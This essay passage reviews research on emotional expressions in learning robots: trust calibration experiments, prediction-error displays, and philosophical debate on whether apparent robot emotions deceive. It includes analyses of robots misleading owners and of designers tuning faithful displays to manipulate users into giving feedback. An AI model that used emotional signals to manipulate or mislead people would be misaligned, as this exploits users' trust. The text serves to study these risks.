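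It also matters which glasses the owner hands over. Someone who gives the poorly performing robot five glasses instead of nine trusts it roughly the right amount, but if they pick the five at random, the robot will still break two or three. A signal before each attempt showing whether the robot is likely to fail could prevent these breakages without changing how often the owner relies on the robot.

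To test whether a display improves calibration, researchers have to vary the robot's competence and its display independently. They could save a robot's policy early and late in training and show people both versions, each with and without the display. For each attempt, participants would decide whether to let the robot do the job or do it themselves. The table gives invented results for three displays.

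| | Reliance on a robot that succeeds 9 times in 10 | Reliance on a robot that succeeds 5 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No display | 70% | 70% |
| Display that improves calibration | 90% | 50% |
| Display that only charms people | 90% | 90% |
| Display that only makes people doubt | 50% | 50% |

The display that improves calibration leaves average reliance at 70%, so researchers who looked only at the average would conclude that it did nothing.

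### Sad faces and apologies

Broekens and Chetouani cite an experiment in which people preferred an expressive robot to a more efficient one, but it did not include an expressive robot that made no mistakes. In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) had a humanoid robot hand polystyrene eggs to 21 people who were pretending to make an omelette. Each person worked with three versions of the robot. Version A was silent and dropped nothing. Version B was also silent, but it dropped an egg and then tried a different way of handing it over. Version C dropped an egg and tried again in the same way as B, but it also talked to people, looked sad when the egg fell and apologised.

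On a scale from 1 to 5, people's trust averaged 2.57 for A, 2.00 for B and 2.66 for C. A and C both scored significantly higher than B but did not differ significantly from each other. Fifteen people would have given the job to C, six to A and none to B, although working with C took about 50% longer.

The mistake lowered trust in the silent robot, but the talking robot with the sad face was just as clumsy and didn't show this loss. To judge calibration, we would need to know how far people trusted an expressive robot that dropped nothing. A score well above the clumsy one's 2.66 would mean that people still distinguished good robots from bad ones, while a similar score would mean that the display hid the difference. The face may also have contributed little, because the talking robot asked people whether they were ready before it handed anything over, and several of them valued this.

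At the end, C asked whether it had got the job. One woman said yes but then chose A in the questionnaire. What people say to an expressive robot is therefore a poor measure of how much they trust it.

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, measured how trust changed from one event to the next. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks and, in another task, counted them. The robot showed a glad face after a success. After a failure it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. In the fetching task, average trust on a scale from 0 to 100 went from 65.3 at the start to 76.5 after the success, 57.0 after the failure and 65.6 after the apology. After the apology, trust recovered 8.6 of the 19.5 points lost, or 44%, before the robot had shown that it would do better next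 time. In the counting task the recovery was 38%.

In the fetching task, participants' ratings of the robot's warmth recovered fully, but their ratings of its competence recovered only partly, from the low 50s to the low 60s. Among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the apology. Every participant saw the sad face and heard the apology, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway as time passed.

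### A friendly robot with wrong answers

Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, come closest to the test that calibration requires. They varied competence and display independently, told people that the robot was still in training, and measured whether people followed its advice when it was wrong. Eighty students took turns with a robot dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that would help them decipher a code. For half the students, the dog found useful cubes. For the others, it found only one useful cube and otherwise came back with useless cubes or none. Within each half, some students had an attentive dog that followed them around, hopped about when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they didn't. The others had a dog that kept its distance and didn't react. A hidden researcher controlled the dog.

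Each participant then solved nine picture puzzles. For each puzzle, the dog walked to the answer it recommended, and then the participant chose. The dog gave everyone the same wrong recommendations on five of the harder puzzles. Manor and colleagues counted how often participants chose the wrong answer the dog had recommended.

The effect of attentiveness depended on competence (p = 0.035). It made little difference to how often people followed the wrong advice of a competent dog they had searched with. But those who had searched with an incompetent dog followed its advice more often if it had been attentive, and no less often than those whose dog had been competent. Trust questionnaires showed the same pattern more strongly (p < 0.001). In interviews, 68% of those with the attentive but incompetent dog expressed high trust in its abilities, and one explained that "it made me feel that I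 could count on it".

The display raised reliance on the less competent robot and had no detectable effect on reliance on the competent one. Manor and colleagues see this as useful for robots that learn from people, because it could preserve trust while the robot is still making mistakes. But it is bad for calibration, and a teacher who trusts a poor learner because it is friendly may also stop correcting it too soon.

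The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of calibration. First, a dog's skill at finding cubes is weak evidence of its skill at solving puzzles, and every dog answered the first three, easy puzzles correctly, so even people whose dog had searched badly had some reason to follow its advice on the harder ones. Second, the main measure counts only wrong advice that people followed, so it can't show whether a cold manner made people reject good advice.

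Communication doesn't always make up for poor performance. In *The Effect of Robot Skill Level and Communication* (2023), people rated their trust in a robot after each sequence of 30 balls. Trust fell significantly when the robot performed poorly (p < 0.001), but its communication made no significant difference on average (p = 0.497). Communication could still have raised trust in the skilled robot and lowered it in the unskilled one, since opposite effects can cancel out in an average.

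### When a good robot looks unsure

Displays can also make people trust a competent robot less than it deserves. Aliasghari and colleagues have studied since 2021 how a learner's gaze and arm movements affect how confident, eager to learn and attentive to the task it seems. Their experiment in *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions* also measured how proficient and calm the robot seemed. Its gaze, speed and pauses systematically affected people's impressions. A designer can therefore make a learner look more confident without teaching it anything. Participants rated the robot but did not have to rely on it, so we don't know whether these impressions would have changed what they let it do. *How Do We Perceive Our Trainee Robots?* (2023), by the same group, examined how a robot's errors and appearance affect its teachers' trust.

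Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, measured reliance. Participants saw two dots flash on a tablet and marked the distance between them from memory. They then saw the estimate of a partner, which they believed to be either the humanoid robot iCub or a computer, and chose a final answer anywhere between the two estimates. If someone's own estimate was 10 cm and the robot's was 12 cm, a final answer of 10.7 cm gave the robot an influence of 0.35, which was the robot's average. It should have been much higher, because the algorithm behind the robot's estimates was more accurate on average than every participant. But nobody received feedback, and people rated their own accuracy slightly above the robot's.

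In the next stage, the partner made the final choice in every other round, sometimes moving a long way towards the participant's estimate and sometimes hardly at all. The more it yielded, the more highly people rated their own accuracy compared with the partner's. With the yielding robot, their first estimates became less accurate (p = 0.004), which suggests that they had stopped learning from its answers. Yet they still moved their final answers as far towards the robot's as before. Zonca and colleagues suggest that people had lost confidence in the robot but didn't want to show it.

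The robot's estimates were accurate whether or not it yielded, so yielding did not indicate how skilled it was. A learning robot that hesitates and looks to its teacher for help could lose people's trust in the same way, even if it is usually right. The result also suggests that researchers should measure reliance when the robot can't "see" the person's choice, because politeness can otherwise hide a loss of trust.

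A display can help people understand a robot without raising their trust. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), body movements helped people predict where a robot would go, but their average confidence in these predictions fell slightly, from about 4.7 to 4.2, and their trust did not rise. Text and sound produced the highest trust ratings. A manufacturer who chose a display by its trust ratings might therefore drop the movements that helped people predict the robot.

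Newer displays of uncertainty are becoming easier to recognise, but a viewer who recognises a robot's hesitance might still rely on it to pick up a full glass. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) designed robot arm movements for confidence, curiosity, hesitance and fear by combining approaches, pauses, retreats, probing and twitches. For every movement, viewers chose the intended state more often than any other. They tested whether people recognised the movements and how intense they found them, but not whether people relied on the arm.

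### Warnings that come true

The most encouraging results come from signals that predict how the next attempt will go. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch, 2021), 32 people took apart car batteries with a virtual robot arm that loosened the screws. Only half of them had an arm that could loosen rusty screws. Before each rusty screw, the arm said "I can" or "I cannot", truthfully in one run and falsely in another. The table compares people's trust in the arm, on a scale from 1 to 7, with their trust in a similar arm that had said nothing.

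| | Silent | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that loosens rusty screws | 5.81 | 5.62 | 4.50 |
| Arm that fails on rusty screws | 3.25 | 4.88 | 4.19 |

Truthful warnings significantly raised trust in the failing arm (p = 0.015), although it still failed on every rusty screw. Whether this increase was justified depends on what participants meant by trust. They would be wrong to trust the arm with a rusty screw, but someone who can take over whenever it says "I cannot" would be right to trust it more than an arm that fails without warning. One question about overall trust can't separate these two meanings, and neither can participants' behaviour, because they had to let the arm go ahead even after a warning.

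Alhaji and colleagues suggest that a robot could use false statements to lower trust that has become too high. This would probably backfire, because people who hear a robot say "I cannot" and then see it succeed learn to ignore its warnings, including true ones.

In two experiments reported in *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction*, Van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues (2016) let people act on a robot's warnings. Participants learned either that the robot's gestures predicted poor performance or that they didn't. People found the robot with predictive gestures more trustworthy, understandable and reliable. Those who had learned the connection also took preventive action right after a warning gesture, which limited the damage from the robot's mistakes. Because both groups saw gestures, the benefit must have come from what the gestures predicted. The owner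 with the ten glasses needs this kind of signal to know which glass to carry by hand.

### The calm but incompetent learner

None of these experiments used a display computed from prediction errors. The Furhat experiment did, but its reliability ratings did not differ between faces and speech, and it did not compare good learners with poor ones.

Prediction errors would be a poor guide to competence, because they only compare results with the robot's own estimates. For example, one robot might finish learning to deliver drinks with a success rate of 90%, and another with a success rate of 10%. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, and the learning rate is small, their estimates settle near 0.9 and 0.1, so both robots' prediction errors average close to zero.

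| | Succeeds 9 times in 10 | Succeeds once in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error after a success | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Prediction error after a failure | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Average size of the errors | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Hope before each attempt | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Fear before each attempt | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Expressions in ten attempts with NAO's threshold of 0.2 | distress once | joy once |

Hope and fear, computed as in the model by Moerland and colleagues, are the same for both robots, and so is the average size of the errors, on which Insight is based. Both robots have a blank face nine times, but the good one looks distressed once and the bad one looks joyful once. This is the only difference an owner could see, and it makes the bad robot seem better.

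An owner who sees every delivery won't be misled by a robot's face. But people want to rely on a robot when they aren't watching, and some results are hard to check, such as whether the floor under the sofa is clean. If they could judge only by the face, they would have reason to trust the wrong robot. A robot that always succeeds and one that always fails would be even harder to tell apart, because both would always look calm.

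A designer could avoid this by showing the value instead of the error. In this example the value is the robot's estimate of its chance of success, so the bad robot could warn people before each attempt that it will probably fail. In tasks with other rewards, the program could count successes separately.

Such a display would still be unreliable early in learning. Suppose a robot that succeeds half the time starts with a value of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5. One time in eight, its first three attempts will all succeed, raising its value to 0.875 and making it look almost as competent as the good robot. The display would therefore also need to show how many attempts the estimate is based on, which is easier to express in a sentence than with a face.

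## Whether displays give a false picture of the robot

An owner can rely on a robot to the right degree and still be wrong about what it is like. Suppose a household robot carries a tray of glasses along the top of a staircase with a frightened face. The owner might conclude any of the following:

- The robot feels fear.
- Its fear will make it keep away from the edge.
- It is thinking about the fall, the broken glasses and the owner's reaction.
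- The staircase is dangerous.

Each of these beliefs can be false even if the display is perfectly faithful, because faithfulness only requires the robot's facial expression to change with the number it represents.

### What the number behind the face leaves open

A fear signal of −0.11, which might appear in the robot's log file, could also set the height of a bar on a screen, and nobody would think the bar was afraid. Broekens and Chetouani define an emotion as a positive or negative reaction that changes future action and is "grounded in bodily and homeostatic sensations", such as hunger. By this definition, a robot that has prediction errors but no bodily needs lacks part of an emotion. Whether such a robot could feel anything at all is a separate question, and looking at its face doesn't help to answer it.

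An owner who believes that fear will keep the robot away from the edge could lose some glasses. Broekens and Chetouani point out that people who see a robot show fear will probably assume it is going to do something about the danger. Designers can let an emotion signal change the robot's rewards, its description of the situation, its learning rate or its choice of action, but they can also have the robot express the signal and do nothing else with it.

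Suppose the robot can reach the kitchen by a shortcut along the edge or by a detour. The shortcut gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and a reward of −10 if the robot falls, so its value is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. The detour always gives 0.8, so the robot takes the shortcut every time. Its fear as it sets off is 0.01 × (−10 − 0.89), or about −0.11, by the formula of Moerland and colleagues. The robot looks frightened but still walks along the edge, so an owner who expects it to turn back does not reach for the tray.

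The designers could make the owner's belief true by subtracting the strength of the fear from the value of the shortcut whenever the robot chooses a route. The shortcut would then count as 0.78, and the robot would take the detour. But it would give up an average reward of 0.09 per trip and stop learning about the edge.

Joy and distress come closer to guiding behaviour, because the prediction error they express also changes a value, though not always by enough to affect the robot's next choice. People may also expect the robot to react to their emotions. Broekens and Chetouani suggest that an angry owner might look for signs of guilt as evidence that the robot has taken in the complaint. A robot that looked guilty but did not use the complaint would mislead the owner, as the frightened robot does.

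People can also credit a robot with richer thoughts than it has. The Insight signal of Hilpert and colleagues can lead people to make this mistake, because a person who has an "Aha!" moment after breaking a vase has understood something about vases. The simulated cleaning robot stored separate values for every combination of its position and the dirt it had already removed, which made 256 states for 64 squares and two patches of dirt. When the robot hit a vase, it lowered the value of one move in one of these states. After it had cleaned another patch, the same move from the same square belonged to a different state, so the robot could hit the same vase again. An expression of insight after the first collision would have faithfully reflected a change in a value, but an owner would have thought the robot had learned more than it had.

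Finally, the display can be wrong about the world. If the family installs a gate at the top of the stairs, the robot will keep showing fear until it learns that it can no longer fall, just as the robot in the corridor looked joyful on its way to a reward that was gone. A faithful display helps somewhat, because it guarantees that the mistake is in the robot's estimates and not in how they are displayed, but it doesn't prevent the owner from believing something false.

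### How people supply the missing emotion

People seem to attribute feelings to expressive robots readily. Those who taught iCub rated it as more able to feel joy after the session in which it smiled. In *Evaluating human perceptions of android robot facial expressions*, Fujii, Ishi and colleagues (2025) studied how a person's own contribution affects such impressions. At Expo 2025 in Osaka, 624 visitors met Nikola, an android that looks like a child of about 13 and can make 63 facial expressions. Each visitor described situations for Nikola to act out. A language model chose fitting emotions, and Nikola made one of the corresponding faces.

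The researchers analysed the 327 conversations that ran smoothly. Some visitors had named an emotion or physical state, as in "when you are happy after winning the lottery", while others had described only the situation, such as being about to arrive late at school. Visitors who had described only the situation agreed slightly more that the robot had expressed emotions towards them (an average of 3.60 versus 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 4, p = 0.026) and found its responses slightly more appropriate (p = 0.047). The two groups' ratings of its empathy did not differ significantly.

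Fujii and colleagues suggest that people who get less information fill the gap with assumptions about why the robot chose its expression. The evidence for this is modest because the differences were small, the tests were one-sided, and visitors chose how to describe the situation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Someone can also agree that a robot "expressed emotions" without believing that it has them.

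If the explanation is right, though, it applies strongly to a learning robot, because the owner usually isn't told why the robot smiles. Nikola's visitors were at least partly right to think the robot had worked out a suitable emotion, since a language model had done so. An owner would be wrong to think this of a robot that displays its prediction errors.

People may make this mistake even when the robot's face is blank. Fujii and colleagues cite research in which people saw different emotions in the same neutral face depending on the context. If a robot correctly predicts that it will drop a glass, its prediction error is zero and it shows no emotion. Its owner might still see remorse in its face after the glass breaks.

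### Is an apparent emotion a deception?

Philosophers disagree about whether a robot that appears to have emotions deceives people. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, counts a signal as deceptive if it violates the expectations that people normally have of such signals and thereby serves some ulterior purpose, whether of the robot or of someone behind it. He distinguishes three kinds of deception:

- **External state deception** concerns the world, for example when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell a treatment.
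- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has an ability or inner state that it lacks.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals an ability or state that the robot does have, for example when it turns its eyes away from someone but keeps filming them with a concealed camera.

By this definition, the robot that shows fear of a gated staircase is not deceiving anyone about the stairs, because it has made a mistake that serves no ulterior purpose. The dispute is mainly about whether its frightened face deceives people about the robot itself.

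Sherry Turkle, whose objection Danaher discusses, thinks such displays trick people into believing their relationship with a robot is mutual. In her words, "simulated feeling is never feeling". A related objection is that a false belief can do harm even if nobody intended to create it. A designer may add the displays only to make a robot easier to teach, but its owner may conclude that it cares about them.

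Critics who judge apparent emotion by its effects worry mainly that people may become attached to a machine that cannot return their affection and neglect other people, a special concern for young children and people with dementia. They also worry that people may overestimate what the robot understands and give it responsibilities it can't handle. For example, parents who have seen a robot look alarmed beside a hot stove might trust it to watch a toddler there, although its display of fear concerned only a loss of its own reward.

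Danaher replies to Turkle with what he calls ethical behaviourism, a claim about what counts as evidence of feelings, not about what feelings are. Nobody can look into another person's mind, so we judge whether a partner's love is genuine by how the partner behaves. Danaher argues that we should judge robots in the same way. He does not accept the lack of a biological brain as a decisive objection, because some people have much less brain tissue than usual but behave normally, and we don't doubt their feelings. He concludes that an emotional expression is not deceptive merely because it comes from a robot.

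This argument offers little support to displays of prediction errors. Danaher requires the behaviour to be consistent and reasonably complete, and notes that painted eyes would not show that a robot can see. A robot that looks frightened and then walks along the edge is inconsistent, and one with four expressions and no other signs of emotion is very incomplete. Danaher's comparison also omits a difference between the robot and the partner. The robot's designers know exactly why it frowns, because they wrote the rule that turns a number below −0.2 into a frown. That rule explains the frown without assuming any feeling, and we have no comparably simple explanation of a partner's affection.

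Defenders of these displays have a different reply, that a display based on the learning process informs people about something real. Broekens and Chetouani want teachers to have intuitive access to the current state of the learning. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whom Danaher also discusses, go further and argue that emotional signals serve to coordinate behaviour, and that their truth depends on how well they do this, not on whether they match an inner state. On this view, the face at the top of the stairs is not false if it gets the owner to take the tray at the right moment.

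A robot's smile can have a basis in its learning process and still mislead people. The smile can correctly show that a result was better than the robot had estimated (a positive prediction error) and wrongly suggest that the robot is pleased. A green light could show the same error without suggesting pleasure. The smile's basis in learning is therefore a reason to display the prediction error, but not to display it as an emotion. To justify the smile, designers would have to show that people understand it better than the light, and that this benefit outweighs the false beliefs the smile encourages.

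#### Lifting the curtain

In 2010, a British group of researchers and specialists from technology, industry, law and the arts looked for a practical compromise. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) sets out the group's five rules, one of which is that designers should not use "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users. The group was thinking of manufacturers who might get a robot toy's attached owner to spend more money by claiming that the toy has needs. It would still allow a robot to give the impression of intelligence, provided that anyone who deals with the robot can find out what it really is. The group compared this to lifting the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*, and considered using bar codes or a public register to give people this information.

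The rules are not binding, although a British standard on robot ethics incorporates them. Boden and colleagues report that the rule about illusions was the hardest to word, and it does not specify which users count as vulnerable. A robot that displays prediction errors could easily meet the rule's central requirement. When the owner taps the frightened face, a screen could state that the robot expects a possible loss, name the fall, and add that this signal does not affect its route. If the owner read it, this note would address all four false beliefs.

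### What people object to

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) reports how 498 participants judged Danaher's three kinds of deception after each read one short story. In the story about a superficial state, a robot works in a furniture shop. While carrying a couch with a colleague, Anita, it says that it will be sore tomorrow and that they don't get paid enough. The story makes clear that the robot has no feelings. Anita, concerned, tells it to stop and asks another worker to help her.

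| What the robot does | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Participants who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
| Complains of soreness and low pay | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |
| Secretly films a guest while cleaning a holiday home | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |

People found the robot's false claim of soreness about as deceptive as the lie about the husband, but they approved of the lie and disapproved of the claim. The reasons they gave may explain the difference. Many said that the lie spared the woman pain. About a quarter of those who read about the couch said that the robot was trying to bond with its colleague, and almost as many saw no justification for the claim.

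People therefore seem to care about the purpose of a false signal at least as much as its falseness. But each kind of deception appeared in only one story, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of deception from the effect of the story. When the robot complained of soreness, another person had to carry the couch. Participants might have minded the deception less if the robot had only pretended to enjoy the work.

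The result also doesn't directly apply to displays of prediction errors, because the soreness didn't correspond to anything inside the robot. A useful follow-up would compare this robot with one that makes the same complaint only when its motors are close to overheating. If people objected only to the invented soreness, designers who insist on faithful displays would have a strong argument, whereas equal objections to both robots would mean that faithfulness does little to make an apparent feeling acceptable.

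Whom participants held responsible also depended on what the robot did. When it filmed a guest, most said that someone else was being deceptive too, usually the owner or manager of the house. When it complained of soreness, about three quarters named only the robot. Danaher recommends always asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. People seem to ask this readily about a hidden camera but seldom about a sad remark, which would benefit a company that wanted to use such remarks to influence its customers.

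### Over-trust, manipulation and two safeguards

Hilpert and colleagues warn in the ethics statement of their paper on Insight that people may take simulated emotions as evidence that a robot is more sentient or more capable than it is, and so rely on it too much. They also warn that designers could use signals resembling distress or satisfaction to manipulate teachers into giving more feedback. Their safeguards are two of their design criteria for Insight. Faithfulness is meant to prevent over-trust, and relevance (correcting a misunderstanding that people actually have) is meant to prevent manipulation.

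Requiring a robot's expressions to be faithful is a weak safeguard against over-trust. It prevents a manufacturer from programming a robot to look as if it is learning when it isn't, but people may still think that a robot with a faithful "Aha!" expression is conscious, or trust a calm but incompetent learner.

A manufacturer can also manipulate people with a faithful display. Suppose a robot shows distress whenever its prediction error is below −0.2, and a failed attempt always earns −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the error halves with each failure, so the robot shows distress three times. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error shrinks by only a tenth each time, so the robot shows distress sixteen times. A company that wanted more feedback from its customers could make the robot learn more slowly, and every display of distress would still match a real error.

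The relevance criterion addresses this case better, because thirteen more sad faces don't correct any misunderstanding. But it depends on the designer's good intentions, which an owner cannot check. Someone outside the company would have to compare how people teach with and without the display, to see whether the additional feedback improves the robot's learning or only produces more data for the company. It would be a warning sign if people rated the robot more leniently with the display, as they may have done when the Mastermind robot looked unsure.

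A third risk, according to Hilpert and colleagues, is that people from different cultures and neurodivergent people may interpret an "Aha!" moment differently. They propose testing the signal with diverse users. Until someone does, designers can't rule out that a display that informs one owner will mislead another.

### When the expression has a different source from the learning

A display can also have no connection to the robot's internal state. Nikola's expressions, for example, came from a language model's interpretation of what the visitor had said, so the robot would have looked just as sad about a lost pet if it had been learning something successfully at the time. A household robot that talks through a language model could have the same problem. After it drops a cup, its learning program might compute an error of −0.8 and make it frown, while the language model generates a cheerful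 reply that everything is fine. The owner would then have to decide which to believe.

Researchers have also begun to study whether the words express anything inside the language model itself. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns of activity that represent emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They call these patterns emotion vectors. In a summary with the same title, Anthropic (2026) reports that the "loving" vector became active before and during a sympathetic reply to a user who said that everything was terrible. Other vectors changed as the danger grew in a scenario that a user described. The activity of positive emotion vectors also correlated with the model's preferences, and the preferences changed when the researchers artificially altered that activity.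 In these cases, the emotional tone of the text matched something inside the model, and the internal state influenced behaviour, unlike fear that a robot only displays.

These results don't show that a language model's emotional words always match its internal state. To test that, researchers would also have to look for friendly replies without the corresponding activity, and for activity that doesn't show in the reply. The vectors also become active when the model reads about characters who show the emotion, so their activity alone doesn't show whose emotion the model is representing, and it is not evidence of feeling. Anthropic's explanation, which doesn't require feeling, is that training pushes models to act like a character with human traits, and that they may develop internal machinery that imitates human psychology to do so.

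Even if the words of the robot with the broken cup perfectly matched the language model's internal state, they would not show whether the robot has learned to grip cups, because a "loving" vector contains no information about that. The designers would have to pass the prediction error and the number of attempts to the language model and check its sentences against the log. The robot could then report that the attempt went worse than predicted and that it has tried this kind of cup only three times.
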